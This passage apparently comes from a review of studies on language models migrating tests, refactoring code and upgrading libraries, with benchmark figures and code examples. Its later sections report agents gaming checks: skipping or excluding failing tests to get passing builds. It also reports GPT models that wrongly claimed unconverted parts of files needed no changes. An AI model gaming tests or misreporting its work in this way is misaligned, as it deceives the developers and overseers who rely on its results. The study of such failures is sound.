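All 36 runs on Airflow, a scheduler for data-processing jobs, failed because of malformed code such as unbalanced `try` and `except` blocks. In the other 444 runs, the two models made only one syntax error. Models that almost always write valid Python are unlikely to fail at it in one project under every prompt. More likely, the code they received was a fragment, or something went wrong when the converted test was put back into its file. This is an inference from the error counts. Alves and colleagues instead describe the errors as faults in the generated code.

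Ray, a system for spreading computation over many machines, had a single test in the experiment, and it failed because of small rounding differences. The frameworks' different default tolerances could explain this, if the test used unittest's `assertAlmostEqual` and the model replaced it with `pytest.approx`, the usual pytest equivalent, without adjusting the tolerance. `assertAlmostEqual` accepts two numbers if their difference rounds to zero at seven decimal places. `approx` allows a difference of one millionth of the expected value or a tiny absolute margin, whichever is larger. If a test expects 0 and gets 0.00000001, it passes with `assertAlmostEqual` and fails with `approx`.

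### The redis-py tests

Redis-py, the Python client for the Redis database, produced 156 of the 247 failures, so how the whole study should be interpreted depends heavily on what went wrong there. Alves and colleagues report that the models replaced clients supplied by fixtures with ones created directly, for example by calling `redis.StrictRedis()`. They say this broke the controlled set-up of shared connections.

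The project's own code makes clear why that matters. In an older version of redis-py, which the Linux distribution Debian keeps in its source archive, the shared fixture `sr` connects to database 9 on the local server. It empties that database before the test and again afterwards. Suppose a test needs an empty database:

```python
def test_starts_empty(sr):
    assert sr.dbsize() == 0
```

A version that creates its own client looks just as reasonable:

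```python
def test_starts_empty():
    client = redis.StrictRedis()
    assert client.dbsize() == 0
```

With no arguments, `StrictRedis()` connects to database 0 without clearing it, so the test's result now depends on what is already stored there. A test that also writes data would leave it behind for the next one. In a later version, which is in Debian's archive too, the fixtures also take the server's address from a command-line option and connect differently when the server is a cluster, a group of machines that act as one database.

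None of this appears in the test itself, so if the direct clients caused the failures, the cause was missing context.

It isn't certain what caused the `TypeError` in all 156 runs. Creating a client directly doesn't normally raise one. Python does raise one when a test method declares a parameter that nothing supplies, as happened with the half-converted shopping cart test, and that would point to a mistake about pytest's rules. An incompatible package version could also have broken every run in the same way, and Alves and colleagues list version differences among the threats to their results. They do not say which 13 tests they used. Running the developers' own pytest versions of the tests in the same environment would show whether any correct answer could have passed.

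### Failures that do involve the framework's rules

Of the 43 failures in the other four projects, 38 came from the music library manager beets and from Cookiecutter, which creates projects from templates. According to Alves and colleagues, the models changed parameters and inheritance in ways that disrupted shared set-up routines.

The frameworks differ in how they prepare tests. In unittest, a test class can inherit its `setUp` from a parent class, which may be in another file. Turning a test method into a plain function removes it from the class, so the inherited `setUp` no longer runs. The model may not have seen the parent class, but the test code would normally include the line naming it, so there was a sign that the test might rely on inherited setup. GPT-4o, which restructured tests more freely, had 26 of these failures, and Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.

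These 38 runs are the best evidence in the study that the models mishandled a framework's rules, but they come from at most seven tests.

### What the prompts changed

Alves and colleagues also looked at the style of the converted code. Both models removed every one of unittest's assertion methods under every prompt, mostly in favour of a plain `assert`. How much else they modernised depended heavily on the prompt. These figures average the two temperatures:

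| Model and prompt | Outputs that kept a test class | Outputs with a fixture | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 88% | 5% | 34 of 80 |
| GPT-4o, one-shot | 3% | 23% | 36 of 80 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 45% | 31% | 39 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, zero-shot | 100% | 0% | 44 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one-shot | 49% | 8% | 38 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, chain-of-thought | 64% | 10% | 42 of 80 |

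With the zero-shot prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 kept the unittest class every time and never wrote a fixture. It also passed more often than with either of the other prompts. On the complex tests, it passed 12 of 20 runs, compared with 8 for one-shot and 10 for chain-of-thought. Changing very little is safe because pytest runs most unittest classes as they are.

Alves and colleagues found that both models rarely used pytest's more advanced features unless the prompt mentioned them. The models mostly translated one construct at a time. A typical omission was parameterisation, which lets one test function run on many sets of inputs. Alves and colleagues connect this pattern with earlier work showing, in their words, that models "focus on reproducing familiar syntax" and do not fully understand the target framework.

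The plain request also partly explains the one-to-one conversion. Someone who asks for a test to be adapted to pytest hasn't asked for a new design, and a careful programmer who couldn't see the rest of the project might well convert it line by line too. The rise in GPT-4o's use of fixtures, from 5% to 31%, also shows that it could produce them when the prompt pointed that way.

Some of the signs Alves and colleagues read as conservatism are also ambiguous. They note that a third of Claude Sonnet 4's outputs still referred to the `unittest` package. But pytest has no mock objects of its own, and projects that use it routinely import them from `unittest`. The fixture file in the later version of redis-py does this, even though it is written entirely for pytest.

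The one-shot results are harder to reconcile with understanding. The worked example contained set-up code in the form of a fixture, and the models copied that pattern into tests that had no shared set-up. A programmer who understood what fixtures are for would have left them out. The models seem to have reproduced a form without considering whether it fit, though they may have taken the example as the style the user wanted. The effect can't have been very large, because under this prompt GPT-4o used fixtures in 9 of its 40 outputs at each temperature, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 3. Those counts include appropriate fixtures, which Alves and colleagues don't report separately.

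### Where the claim comes from

The sentence about familiar syntax cites two studies. Neither study had models migrate code or tested knowledge of a framework.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation*, studied models that get stuck. A model may write one `elif` branch after another, each with a slightly different condition, until it runs out of room. Each repetition makes the next one more likely. Dong and colleagues built a method that follows the grammar of the code during generation, notices when a structure repeats, and lowers the score of the tokens that would continue it:

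new score = old score × 0.9ⁿ

Here n is how many times the pattern has appeared, so after ten repetitions the score falls to about 35% of its original value. They tested this mainly on CodeLlama-7B, a small open model from 2023. On 1,024 fragments of real repositories that tend to trigger such loops, the share of outputs that compiled rose from 30% to 64%. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python functions, the share of correct answers rose from 30.1% to 32.5%.

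Dong and colleagues study models that repeat grammatical patterns, which could be loosely compared to a model copying a fixture out of an example. They write that the reasons for the repetition "remain unclear" and leave them for later work. Their study contains no evidence about what models understand.

The other citation, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Class-Level Code Generation* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is more relevant. It tests whether models that write good single functions can also write a whole class. Its benchmark, ClassEval, has 100 handwritten Python tasks with 412 methods, most of which depend on other parts of the same class. The model receives a skeleton with the name, description and expected behaviour of each method, and must fill in the code.

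The test covered eleven models from 2022 and 2023. GPT-4, the best of them, got 85.4% of HumanEval's functions right but only 37.0% of the classes. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a class counts only if all its methods work. But GPT-4 also got only 62.5% of the individual methods right. All the models were better at using a class's stored data than at calling its other methods. In one case, GPT-3.5's code had to look up the healthy weight range for a woman in a list with one entry for men and one for women. The code always searched the men's entry, so the program crashed.

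These are failures to follow how the parts of a program depend on one another, which Du and colleagues describe as a limited ability to satisfy "syntactic or semantic constraints in the code context". They support a general doubt about models of that period, but they aren't evidence about how well the models understood frameworks, because the models wrote new classes from a description, with everything they needed in the prompt. The study also deliberately left out tasks such as network programming and graphical interfaces, where a framework usually does much of the work.

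When Du and colleagues also added a sentence asking GPT-3.5 to pay special attention to dependencies, its score rose from 26% to 29%. That is three more classes out of a hundred, so the reminder helped at most a little.

The claim that models reproduce syntax without understanding a framework's semantics is therefore a hypothesis. Most of its support comes from two findings of the pytest experiment, the 38 failures in beets and Cookiecutter and the fixtures copied from the example. Both findings rest on few tests and on models that are now old, GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025).

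How much a newer model would improve on these results depends on why each run failed. It might choose a better tolerance for Ray's rounding and detect that a test in beets relies on a parent class. But given only the test code, it would still lack the information that redis-py empties database 9 before every test.

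## Refactoring within one codebase

Moving a test from unittest to pytest requires knowledge of two frameworks. Refactoring requires less, because the program keeps its framework and the old code shows how to use it. If a model changes what the program does during a refactoring, the cause can't be an unfamiliar target framework, but it could be missing context or a failure to apply rules the model knows.

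### Fifty papers, mostly on old models

*Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (Martinez, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of refactoring by language models. The researchers searched eight digital libraries for work published between November 2022 and September 2025 and found 867 results. They had 558 after removing duplicates, 79 after reading titles and abstracts, and 50 after reading the full texts. They accepted only peer-reviewed papers on models that generate code.

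Researchers reported erroneous or unreliable code in 25 of the 50 papers, trouble with large codebases or with changes across several files in 22, and models misreading what the developer wanted in 17. These counts of papers don't show how often refactorings fail, and the rates in individual papers vary widely. Liu and colleagues found bugs in 5% of Gemini's refactorings of Java files and 7.2% of ChatGPT's. When Midolo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite Java loops in a newer style, only 29% of the results compiled.

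Choi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo simplify the most complex methods in 17 Java projects, one at a time. According to the review, 45.5% of the rewritten methods were at first "non-plausible". In this research, "plausible" code usually compiles and passes the available tests, so the figure probably includes both code that could not run and code that did the wrong thing. The method was still useful because they rejected versions that failed the tests. After 20 rounds, the projects' average complexity had fallen by up to 10.4%.

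About half of the 50 papers in the review used GPT-3.5, and most of the rest used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Only one lists reasoning models such as o3, which it used to assess and name classes in a design. The review therefore describes models from roughly 2022 to 2024.

Its findings on missing context may have held up better, since no model can use code it hasn't seen. Batole and colleagues studied Move Method, a refactoring that moves a method to the class where it fits best. Up to 80% of the language model's suggestions were hallucinations, often because it could not pick a suitable class. Supplying the whole project distracted the model with irrelevant code. The hallucinations disappeared when the researchers first used a programming editor's analysis to filter out unrelated classes.

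### Giving the model the rules

Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring with LLMs*, tested whether models refactor better when the prompt explains how. They used the 61 types of refactoring in a well-known catalogue by the programmer Martin Fowler, and two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Each model received five kinds of instruction:

- the name of the refactoring
- the name and two worked examples
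- the name and Fowler's steps for a human programmer
- the name and a formal rule from Ref-Finder, a tool that detects past refactorings (for a renamed method, the rule says that one method vanished, another appeared and their bodies are similar)
- only the general goal of making the code better without changing its behaviour

Two researchers judged the results on the catalogue's short examples. They left out the second kind of instruction here because its worked examples came from the same book.

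| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 54% | 90% |
| Fowler's steps | 84% | 100% |
| Formal rule (46 types only) | 67% | 100% |
| General goal | 30% | 36% |

The steps raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 30 points, which suggests that it often didn't know what a refactoring's name required. DeepSeek-V3 mostly did know, though it may have seen these public examples in training. In the last row, the models had to guess which refactoring the researchers had in mind, so a low score there doesn't mean that the code was broken.

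Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues then tried 53 real refactorings from two Java projects, the parser generator ANTLR4 and the testing framework JUnit. Scripts put each rewritten method back into its project, compiled it and ran the project's tests. Here the instructions made little difference. Depending on the instructions, 39% to 51% of GPT-4o-mini's refactorings compiled, compared with 38% to 47% of DeepSeek-V3's. GPT-4o-mini did best when the prompt gave only the refactoring's name. The code seldom failed to compile because the model lacked information about the refactoring.

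### Failures of syntax and failures of meaning

If models had mastered syntax and lacked only an understanding of behaviour, their code would almost always compile and then do the wrong thing. The errors in the real projects look quite different. These are the totals over five runs:

| Failure | GPT-4o-mini, 1,059 attempts | DeepSeek-V3, 1,045 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical: the text contains something that is not a valid Java symbol | 238 | 240 |
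| Parsing: the symbols are valid, but their order breaks Java's grammar | 34 | 33 |
| Compilation: the grammar is correct, but the compiler still rejects the code | 273 | 281 |

The first two rows are failures of syntax. At face value, about a quarter of the attempts were not even valid Java, which would count heavily against the idea that models have mastered syntax. The lexical errors are suspicious, however. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues give this example from DeepSeek-V3:

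```java
System.out.format("closure at rule stop %s\
", config);
```

The string should presumably end in `\n`, Java's notation for a new line, but a real line break has replaced the `n`. GPT-4o-mini failed in the same cases, and both models made 47 or 48 lexical errors in every run, all of them in ANTLR4. Two different models are unlikely to make the same errors so consistently. A script that saved the code as JSON and converted it back incorrectly would produce exactly this damage. If this inference is right, genuine syntax errors occurred in only about 3% of attempts.

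Some of those were certainly the model's own. GPT-4o-mini once began a method with `public constructor TestCase(String name) or TestCase()`, although Java has no keyword `constructor` and no `or`. So a small model from 2024 had nearly, but not fully, mastered Java's syntax.

The most common cause of the compilation errors was a variable or method that did not exist where the model used it. In one JUnit test, DeepSeek-V3 called `assertNotNull` without the import that makes it available. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues attribute most of these errors to missing context, because the prompt contained only the code to change. The errors were not failures of syntax, and most were not misunderstandings of Java.

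Semantic failures appeared only in code that compiled, and there were few of them. DeepSeek-V3's code caused no new test failures with four of the five kinds of instruction. Most of GPT-4o-mini's new failures came from one type of refactoring, which replaces nested conditions with early exits from a method. The projects' tests may have missed some failures, so the true count could be higher.

### Passing the tests with changed behaviour

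Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, checked behaviour more thoroughly. They had six models simplify or speed up short Python programs from three public benchmarks. The prompt included the whole program and an instruction to return it unchanged if no safe improvement was possible. Dristi and Dwyer then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted any difference in output as changed behaviour.

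Excluding refactorings that did not compile or took too long, 933 of 3,538 (26%) behaved differently from the original code. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Neither missing files nor an unfamiliar framework can explain these failures. But the programs are standalone exercises, and most of the models were already old when the study appeared.

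Of the 933 programs whose behavior changed, 202 passed every test that came with their benchmark. If all the unchanged programs passed too, about 7% of the refactorings that passed had changed the program's behavior. The benchmark with 21 tests per problem missed 22% of the changed programs, about the same share as the one with three. The generated inputs can prove that two programs differ, but agreement on a finite number of inputs is weaker evidence that they behave the same, according to *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026).

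A framework adds ways to change behaviour that are hard to find by reading the code. Suppose that a Spring application keeps the loop that imports orders in its own class:

```java
@Service
public class OrderImporter {
    private final OrderService orders;

    public OrderImporter(OrderService orders) {
        this.orders = orders;
    }

    public void importOrders(List<Order> batch) {
        for (Order order : batch) {
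            orders.place(order);
        }
    }
}
```

The loop uses nothing except `OrderService`, so moving it there is a textbook case of Move Method:

```java
@Service
public class OrderService {

    public void importOrders(List<Order> batch) {
        for (Order order : batch) {
            place(order);
        }
    }

    @Transactional
    public void place(Order order) {
        insertOrder(order);
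        reduceStock(order);
    }
}
```

Both versions do the same thing by Java's rules, but not under Spring's default settings. The move turns a call from another object into a call within one object, so `place` loses its transaction. A test that imports three valid orders and counts them will still pass, because the difference appears only when a stock update fails.

### Agents working on whole repositories

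Coding agents can open the rest of a project and compile their changes, which should prevent most of the missing names and imports. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 170 real refactorings by developers, in seven programming languages. The developers had changed an average of 11.5 source files per refactoring. Experts rewrote each task description and removed tests that were too narrow or checked unstated requirements. An agent completed a task only if its code passed every remaining test.

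The best of six models, GPT-5.2, completed 41.2% of the tasks when it worked through OpenHands, a toolkit for running and editing code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38.8%. With a simpler toolkit, GPT-5.2 completed only 21.8%. It had the same knowledge of code both times, so a lack of knowledge can't explain all the failures.

Shi and colleagues traced most failures to incomplete refactoring. The agents often changed the central files correctly but did not update other places that depended on them, such as configuration files, test fixtures and code that called a changed method. The tests also check that the refactoring took place, so a task can fail because it is incomplete even if the program's behaviour has not changed. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so current agents may well complete more.

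### Choosing what to refactor

Tests don't show whether a refactoring was worth doing, so *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) also compares agents' changes with those of the project's developers. Its 100 refactorings changed 92 files on average. For each one, a language model wrote rules that search the code for patterns the developers had removed or introduced, about 81 per task. An agent's score is the share of these rules that its code satisfies, or zero if the project's tests show a major regression.

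In the first part of the study, the agents received a detailed description of the refactoring. These are the results for three of the five models:

| Model | Rules satisfied | Tasks that passed the tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 76% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 70% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 43% | 32.1% |

The models differed most in whether the program still worked after refactoring. In the cases that Thillen and colleagues examined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran indiscriminate search-and-replace commands over the repository, while GPT-5.2 made individual edits. Search-and-replace treats code as text, so this is the clearest case here of an agent working on surface form. Claude may still have been able to tell the occurrences apart and used search-and-replace because it is cheaper. GPT-5.2's runs cost about 50% more.

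In the second part, the agents received only a hint, averaging 38 characters, about the area to improve. GPT-5.2's score fell to 7.9%, though this was the highest of the five. Some agents focused on a detail such as a typo in a class name. Others added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements.

A low score here is weak evidence of poor understanding. Codebases usually allow several sensible refactorings, and Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that scoring by agreement with the original developers misses some of them. They also did not have other programmers attempt the tasks, so we don't know how well a person would do with the same hint.

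GPT-5.2's score nearly doubled, to 15.1%, when it had to write a plan before editing. The plan gave it no new information about what the developers had done, so the model could evidently come closer to their choice than its attempts without a plan suggested. But its changes also became two to three times larger, and larger changes may satisfy more rules just by touching more code.

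## Upgrading and replacing libraries

A refactored program still runs on the same libraries. Upgrading a library may change the code behind a program's calls while the calls stay the same, whereas replacing a library means changing the calls too. Both jobs centre on the library's API (application programming interface), the functions, classes and arguments it offers to other programs.

A programmer can write down part of the work as an API mapping, a list that pairs each old call with its new counterpart. For example, one line can record that version 2.0 of NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, moved the function `compare_chararrays` from `numpy` to `numpy.char`. The mapping is enough, even for someone who doesn't know how either library works, when each new call takes the same values and does the same thing as the old one, and when nothing else in the project depends on the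 old library.

### Writing for the stated version

Language models have usually seen several versions of a popular library in training, often with nothing to indicate which version a piece of code needs. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *CODEMENV*, tested whether models can keep the versions apart. They collected changed functions from the release notes of 19 Python and Java packages and had GPT-4 write short programs that use them, 922 in all. A model receives a program and a target version, but no documentation, and has three tasks:

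- find every function that won't work in the target version
- describe each change, including roughly which version introduced it and what replaced the function
- rewrite the program so that it gives the same outputs in three test cases

The "easy" Python programs contain one incompatible line and the "hard" ones two or three. These are the shares of Python programs that three of the nine models rewrote correctly at the first attempt:

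| Model | Old to new, easy | Old to new, hard | New to old, easy | New to old, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 27% | 32% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 21% | 30% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 7% | 25% | 7% |

Finding incompatible functions and fixing them were separate skills. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best of six models at finding the functions but the worst of these three at rewriting the programs. GPT-4o correctly described the change for only 22% of the easy Python programs, fewer than it rewrote correctly. The descriptions were marked strictly, but evidently a model can sometimes write the right call without being able to recall how the function changed.

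Cheng and colleagues conclude that models know newer functions better, which would make upgrading easier than downgrading. But the mix of changes they tested could also explain their data. The upgrade programs use functions that a later version replaced or removed, while the downgrade programs use functions that a later version replaced or added. The Python changes include 79 additions and 35 removals, so the model more often has no equivalent function when downgrading and has to write one itself.

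Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, had models write new code for a stated library version instead of converting old code. Each of their 328 problems depends on a documented change in one of 26 Python libraries. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. Hidden tests run the code with the stated version installed.

The strongest models passed 48% to 51% of the problems, with o1 at 51.2% and GPT-4o at 49.1%. Claude Sonnet 4, the newest model in the study, reached 59.4% with retrieved documentation. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

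One problem concerns a function that kept its name and changed its behaviour. SciPy, a library for scientific computing, has a function `linalg.expm` that computes the exponential of a matrix. Later versions accept a whole batch of matrices, but version 1.8.1 accepts only one. The problem specified 1.8.1 and asked for the exponentials of a batch `A`:

```python
linalg.expm(A)                          # fails in 1.8.1
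np.stack([linalg.expm(m) for m in A])   # works in 1.8.1
```

GPT-4.5 wrote the first line and explained that SciPy should naturally handle a batch. That matches the newer behaviour, although the model may have guessed from similar functions. After seeing the error message "expected a square matrix", it wrote a version of the second line.

An API mapping between the versions would list `expm` as unchanged. The mistake here was easy to find because the old version raises an error. Code written for 1.8.1 would still work after the upgrade, since a loop over single matrices is valid in both versions.

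That also limits what a pass in *GitChameleon 2.0* can show. In another problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to use a version of SciPy that accepts batches to check whether every matrix in a batch is invertible. It looped over the matrices anyway and passed. Such cautious code works whether or not the model knows the version, which may partly explain why models did best on changes of behaviour. They solved 55% to 65% of those at the first attempt, but only 25% to 50% of the problems about newly added features. Changes of behaviour were also the rarest kind in the set.

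Misra and colleagues found that the release year made little difference to how well models did in most settings, which suggests that models don't simply write for the newest version they have seen. Some errors had nothing to do with versions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro called `log_cdf`, a method that the machine-learning library PyTorch doesn't have but a similar library does.

When models saw the error from one visible test and could try again, GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 44% to 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 49% to 66%. The models could therefore often write code for the right version once something pointed to the mistake. But an error message can give away the answer, as in a problem about the plotting library seaborn, where the message named the two arguments the model should have used. The gap between visible and hidden test scores also widened after the retries, so some repairs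 satisfied only the visible test.

### Replacing one library with another

When one library replaces another, the model can't rely on the old calls still working. Islam, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Library Migration*, collected 314 cases in which Python developers had replaced one library with another. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o the old files one at a time, with the names of both libraries and an instruction to change nothing else. They compared each model's code with the developers' version, accepting correct alternatives, and ran the projects' tests where they could.

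| | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual changes made correctly | 89% | 89% | 94% |
| Migrations with every change correct and no other change in behaviour | 26% | 49% | 57% |
| Migrations that passed the tests | 9 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

The first row looks better than the other two partly because a migration needs many changes to all be correct. If each change independently had a 94% chance of being right, a migration with ten changes would be entirely right only 54% of the time.

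The first row also leaves out migrations for which the model returned no complete answer or returned invalid Python. GPT-4o failed this way on 16 of the 314 migrations, but those 16 contained 914 of the 2,910 changes. If they count as failures, GPT-4o made 64% of all changes correctly. Most of these failures happened because the files were too long for the models' output limits in 2024, so they are weak evidence that the models don't know the libraries.

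The test results rest on few cases, because most projects had no tests, tests that no longer ran, or tests that never reached the changed code. With 16 successes in 25, GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Some failures also had causes other than model error. The prompt named no version of the new library, and the models usually wrote for the latest one, while the tests ran with the version that was current when the developers switched. Some code that was correct for the latest version therefore failed. In other cases the developers had changed the program's behaviour in the same commit, and their tests checked for the new behaviour.

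Of GPT-4o's 129 incorrect changes, 107 used the wrong function or the wrong arguments, 12 left the old call in place, and 10 deleted code that should have stayed. GPT-4o got 98% of the import statements right, but only 77% of the changes in which an argument needed a new value or type.

The clearest example involves two libraries that repeat a failed operation after a pause. The older one, retrying, measures the pause in milliseconds, while its replacement, tenacity, measures it in seconds:

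```python
@retry(wait_fixed=2000)          # retrying: waits 2 seconds
@retry(wait=wait_fixed(2000))    # tenacity: waits 33 minutes
@retry(wait=wait_fixed(2))       # tenacity: waits 2 seconds
```

Mapping names produces the second line. It raises no error, and a test would catch the mistake only by making an operation fail and measuring the wait. Of the 28 conversions of this kind in the data, GPT-4o got three right and the other two models got one each.

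This is good evidence that the models copied a value without applying the rule that gives it meaning. Whether they knew the rule is less clear, because Islam and colleagues didn't ask them about tenacity's units. GPT-4o's three correct answers suggest it could recall the rule at least sometimes.

Other results suggest that the models did more than swap names. Python's `argparse` returns the command-line arguments to the program, whereas the library `click` uses labels above a function to decide which arguments to pass to it. Moving from one to the other requires reorganising the code, and the three models made 94% of those changes correctly. In another project, GPT-4o replaced the networking library eventlet with gevent. It also added `async_mode='gevent'` to a call into a third library, Flask-SocketIO, which worked with eventlet by default. A mapping between eventlet and gevent wouldn't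 include that argument.

The models also changed code unrelated to the migration, despite being told not to. They replaced general exception types with narrower ones, so an error that the old program caught might stop the new one. Llama sometimes deleted unrelated code. The GPT models sometimes converted only the first part of a large file and wrongly stated that the rest needed no changes.

### Converted calls and passing tests

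SQLAlchemy is a widely used library that lets Python programs work with databases through Python classes. Version 2 introduced a new way to declare database columns and write queries. Almeida, Xavier and Valente (2024), in *Automatic Library Migration Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 upgrade a small to-do-list application with four database columns, 18 methods and four tests. They also asked it to add type annotations and make the code asynchronous, so that the program could do other work while waiting for the database. They converted the tests by hand so that the tests checked only GPT-4's application code.

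| Prompt | Columns converted | Methods converted | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 of 4 | 16 of 18 | 0 of 4 |
| With an example of migrated code | 4 of 4 | 13 of 18 | 4 of 4 |
| With the example and a list of steps | 4 of 4 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 4 |

The last prompt converted the most code, but the program didn't start because GPT-4 had imported one function from the wrong module, an error that was trivial to fix. The prompt with only an example left five methods unconverted, yet the resulting program passed every test. So the share of converted code can be a poor guide to whether a program works.

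In a later study, *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration*, the same researchers (Almeida, Xavier and Valente, 2025) asked GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which can run programs, to upgrade ten projects using GPT-4o. They counted by hand every place that needed a change and defined "migration coverage" as the share that the agent changed correctly. Whenever the agent asked a question, they answered "keep going".

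They report a median migration coverage of 100% and a median of 39.75% of tests passing. The gap between these medians is less certain than it looks, because they also state that five of the ten projects passed more than 80% of their tests and that a sixth, the to-do-list application, passed 50%, which would put the median at 65% or higher. Pooling all the projects also reverses the order, with 45% of the places to be migrated converted and 54% of tests passing, compared with 88% before the upgrade. The sqlalchemy-adapter project lowers the pooled coverage because it contained 124 of these places and the agent converted fewer than 10% of them.

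The best support for the contrast comes from three projects in which the agent converted at least 80% of the places that needed converting, but the migrated code passed fewer than 80% of the tests. One failure in the study was a real change in behaviour. Before the migration, paracelsus, a tool that draws database diagrams, described a column as "True if post is published, nullable", and afterwards it put the two parts in the opposite order.

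The request for asynchronous code probably made the task much harder than a version upgrade. When a function becomes asynchronous, its callers have to wait for its result explicitly, and so do their callers. A list of replaced SQLAlchemy calls doesn't include these changes, because they are in the project's own code.

The problem with sqlalchemy-adapter had the same cause. The project used an old version of the casbin library that didn't support asynchronous code. The agent noticed the conflict, installed a different package that lacked a class the project needed, and then got stuck in a loop until the researchers stopped it. Upgrading casbin would have solved the problem. Almeida and colleagues describe asynchronous code as a core requirement of the migration to version 2, but that requirement came from the prompt, and SQLAlchemy 2 also supports synchronous code.

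In another project, db_to_sqlite, the agent marked 18 of the 19 failing tests to be skipped if a certain library was missing. When the researchers installed the library and removed the marks, the tests still failed.

### Upgrading Java

If a benchmark checks only whether tests pass, an agent that can edit the project can improve its score by deleting the tests that fail. Two benchmarks of upgrades from Java 8 (2014) to Java 17 (2021) guard against this in different ways. Both use open-source projects built with Maven, a tool that reads a project's settings and list of libraries from a `pom.xml` file, compiles the code and runs the tests.

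Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MigrationBench*, collected 5,102 projects and selected 300 of them as a harder set, with more large projects. They define two levels of success. A "minimal" migration must meet four conditions:

- the project builds and passes its tests under Java 17
- the compiled files are really in Java 17's format
- the names of the test methods are the same as before
- at least as many tests run as before

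A "maximal" migration must also use the latest major version of each library the project depends on, as given in a list of the 240 most common libraries.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent completed a minimal migration in 71.67% of the 300 projects and a maximal one in 53.33%. These are the newest scores in this group of studies, though stronger models have come out since Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025.

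The 53.33% rate depended on asking the agent to upgrade the libraries. The basic agent, whose prompt required only a successful build under Java 17, achieved a maximal migration in 46 projects (15%). Nobody had asked it to upgrade the libraries, so the low rate wasn't a failure of understanding. Other versions of the agent were told to upgrade them, and some could also look up current version numbers. A model can't know about releases that came out after its training, so the lookup provided that information.

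*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses projects whose tests check a migration more thoroughly. Half of the 300 *MigrationBench* projects have at most eight test cases, while each of the 228 *FreshBrew* projects has tests that run at least 50% of its lines. *FreshBrew* also includes only projects that failed to build under Java 17. This excluded most candidates, because about 73% of the 6,554 projects that worked under Java 8 also built under Java 17 without any changes. Upgrading those projects would not have required even an API mapping.

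An agent has to pass three checks in turn. The project must compile, the original tests must pass, and test coverage must not fall by more than five percentage points. Deleting a test, or the code it tests, lowers coverage. These are the results for five of the systems:

| System | Compiles | Tests also pass | Coverage also holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
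| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 34.2% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% | 10.7% |
| OpenRewrite (fixed rules, no model) | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The last row comes closest to testing API mapping on its own. OpenRewrite applies expert-written rules that replace outdated calls and update build settings. It got over half of the projects to compile, but only 7% to pass their tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenRewrite is designed to save programmers time, not to finish a migration alone, and it couldn't process 69 of the projects. Among the 159 it could process, 78% compiled and 10% passed. So in projects that needed real work, replacing calls was usually enough for the code to compile, but rarely enough for it to pass the tests.

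The native-lib-loader project illustrates a change that no list of calls would cover. One of its tests assumed that the object that loads a program's classes was a `URLClassLoader`. That was true in the Java 8 environment, but Java's specification never guaranteed it, and it stopped being true in Java 9. The type and its methods still exist, so there is no call to replace. GPT-4.1 edited the test so that it is silently skipped on newer versions of Java.

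In the DaisyDiff project, Gemini 2.5 Flash got a successful build by adding a setting to `pom.xml` that excluded the two failing tests. Coverage fell, so the attempt failed the third check, for coverage. About one in six of the model's migrations that passed the tests failed this check.

*MigrationBench* would probably catch the DaisyDiff case, because fewer tests ran. It might well accept the test that skips itself, which keeps its name and may still count as having run. The coverage check can also miss gaming. May and colleagues examined 50 migration attempts by hand and found that legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, while every drop of more than five points came from an agent gaming the checks. But many smaller drops also came from gaming, so the 52.3% probably includes some migrations that shouldn't count.

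A language model sorted the failures by cause, and the researchers agreed with it in 19 of the 20 cases they checked. More than 70% of DeepSeek-V3's failures came from getting stuck in loops, inventing commands or making useless edits, which is weak evidence about its knowledge of Java. GPT-4.1 struggled mostly with incompatible Java APIs.

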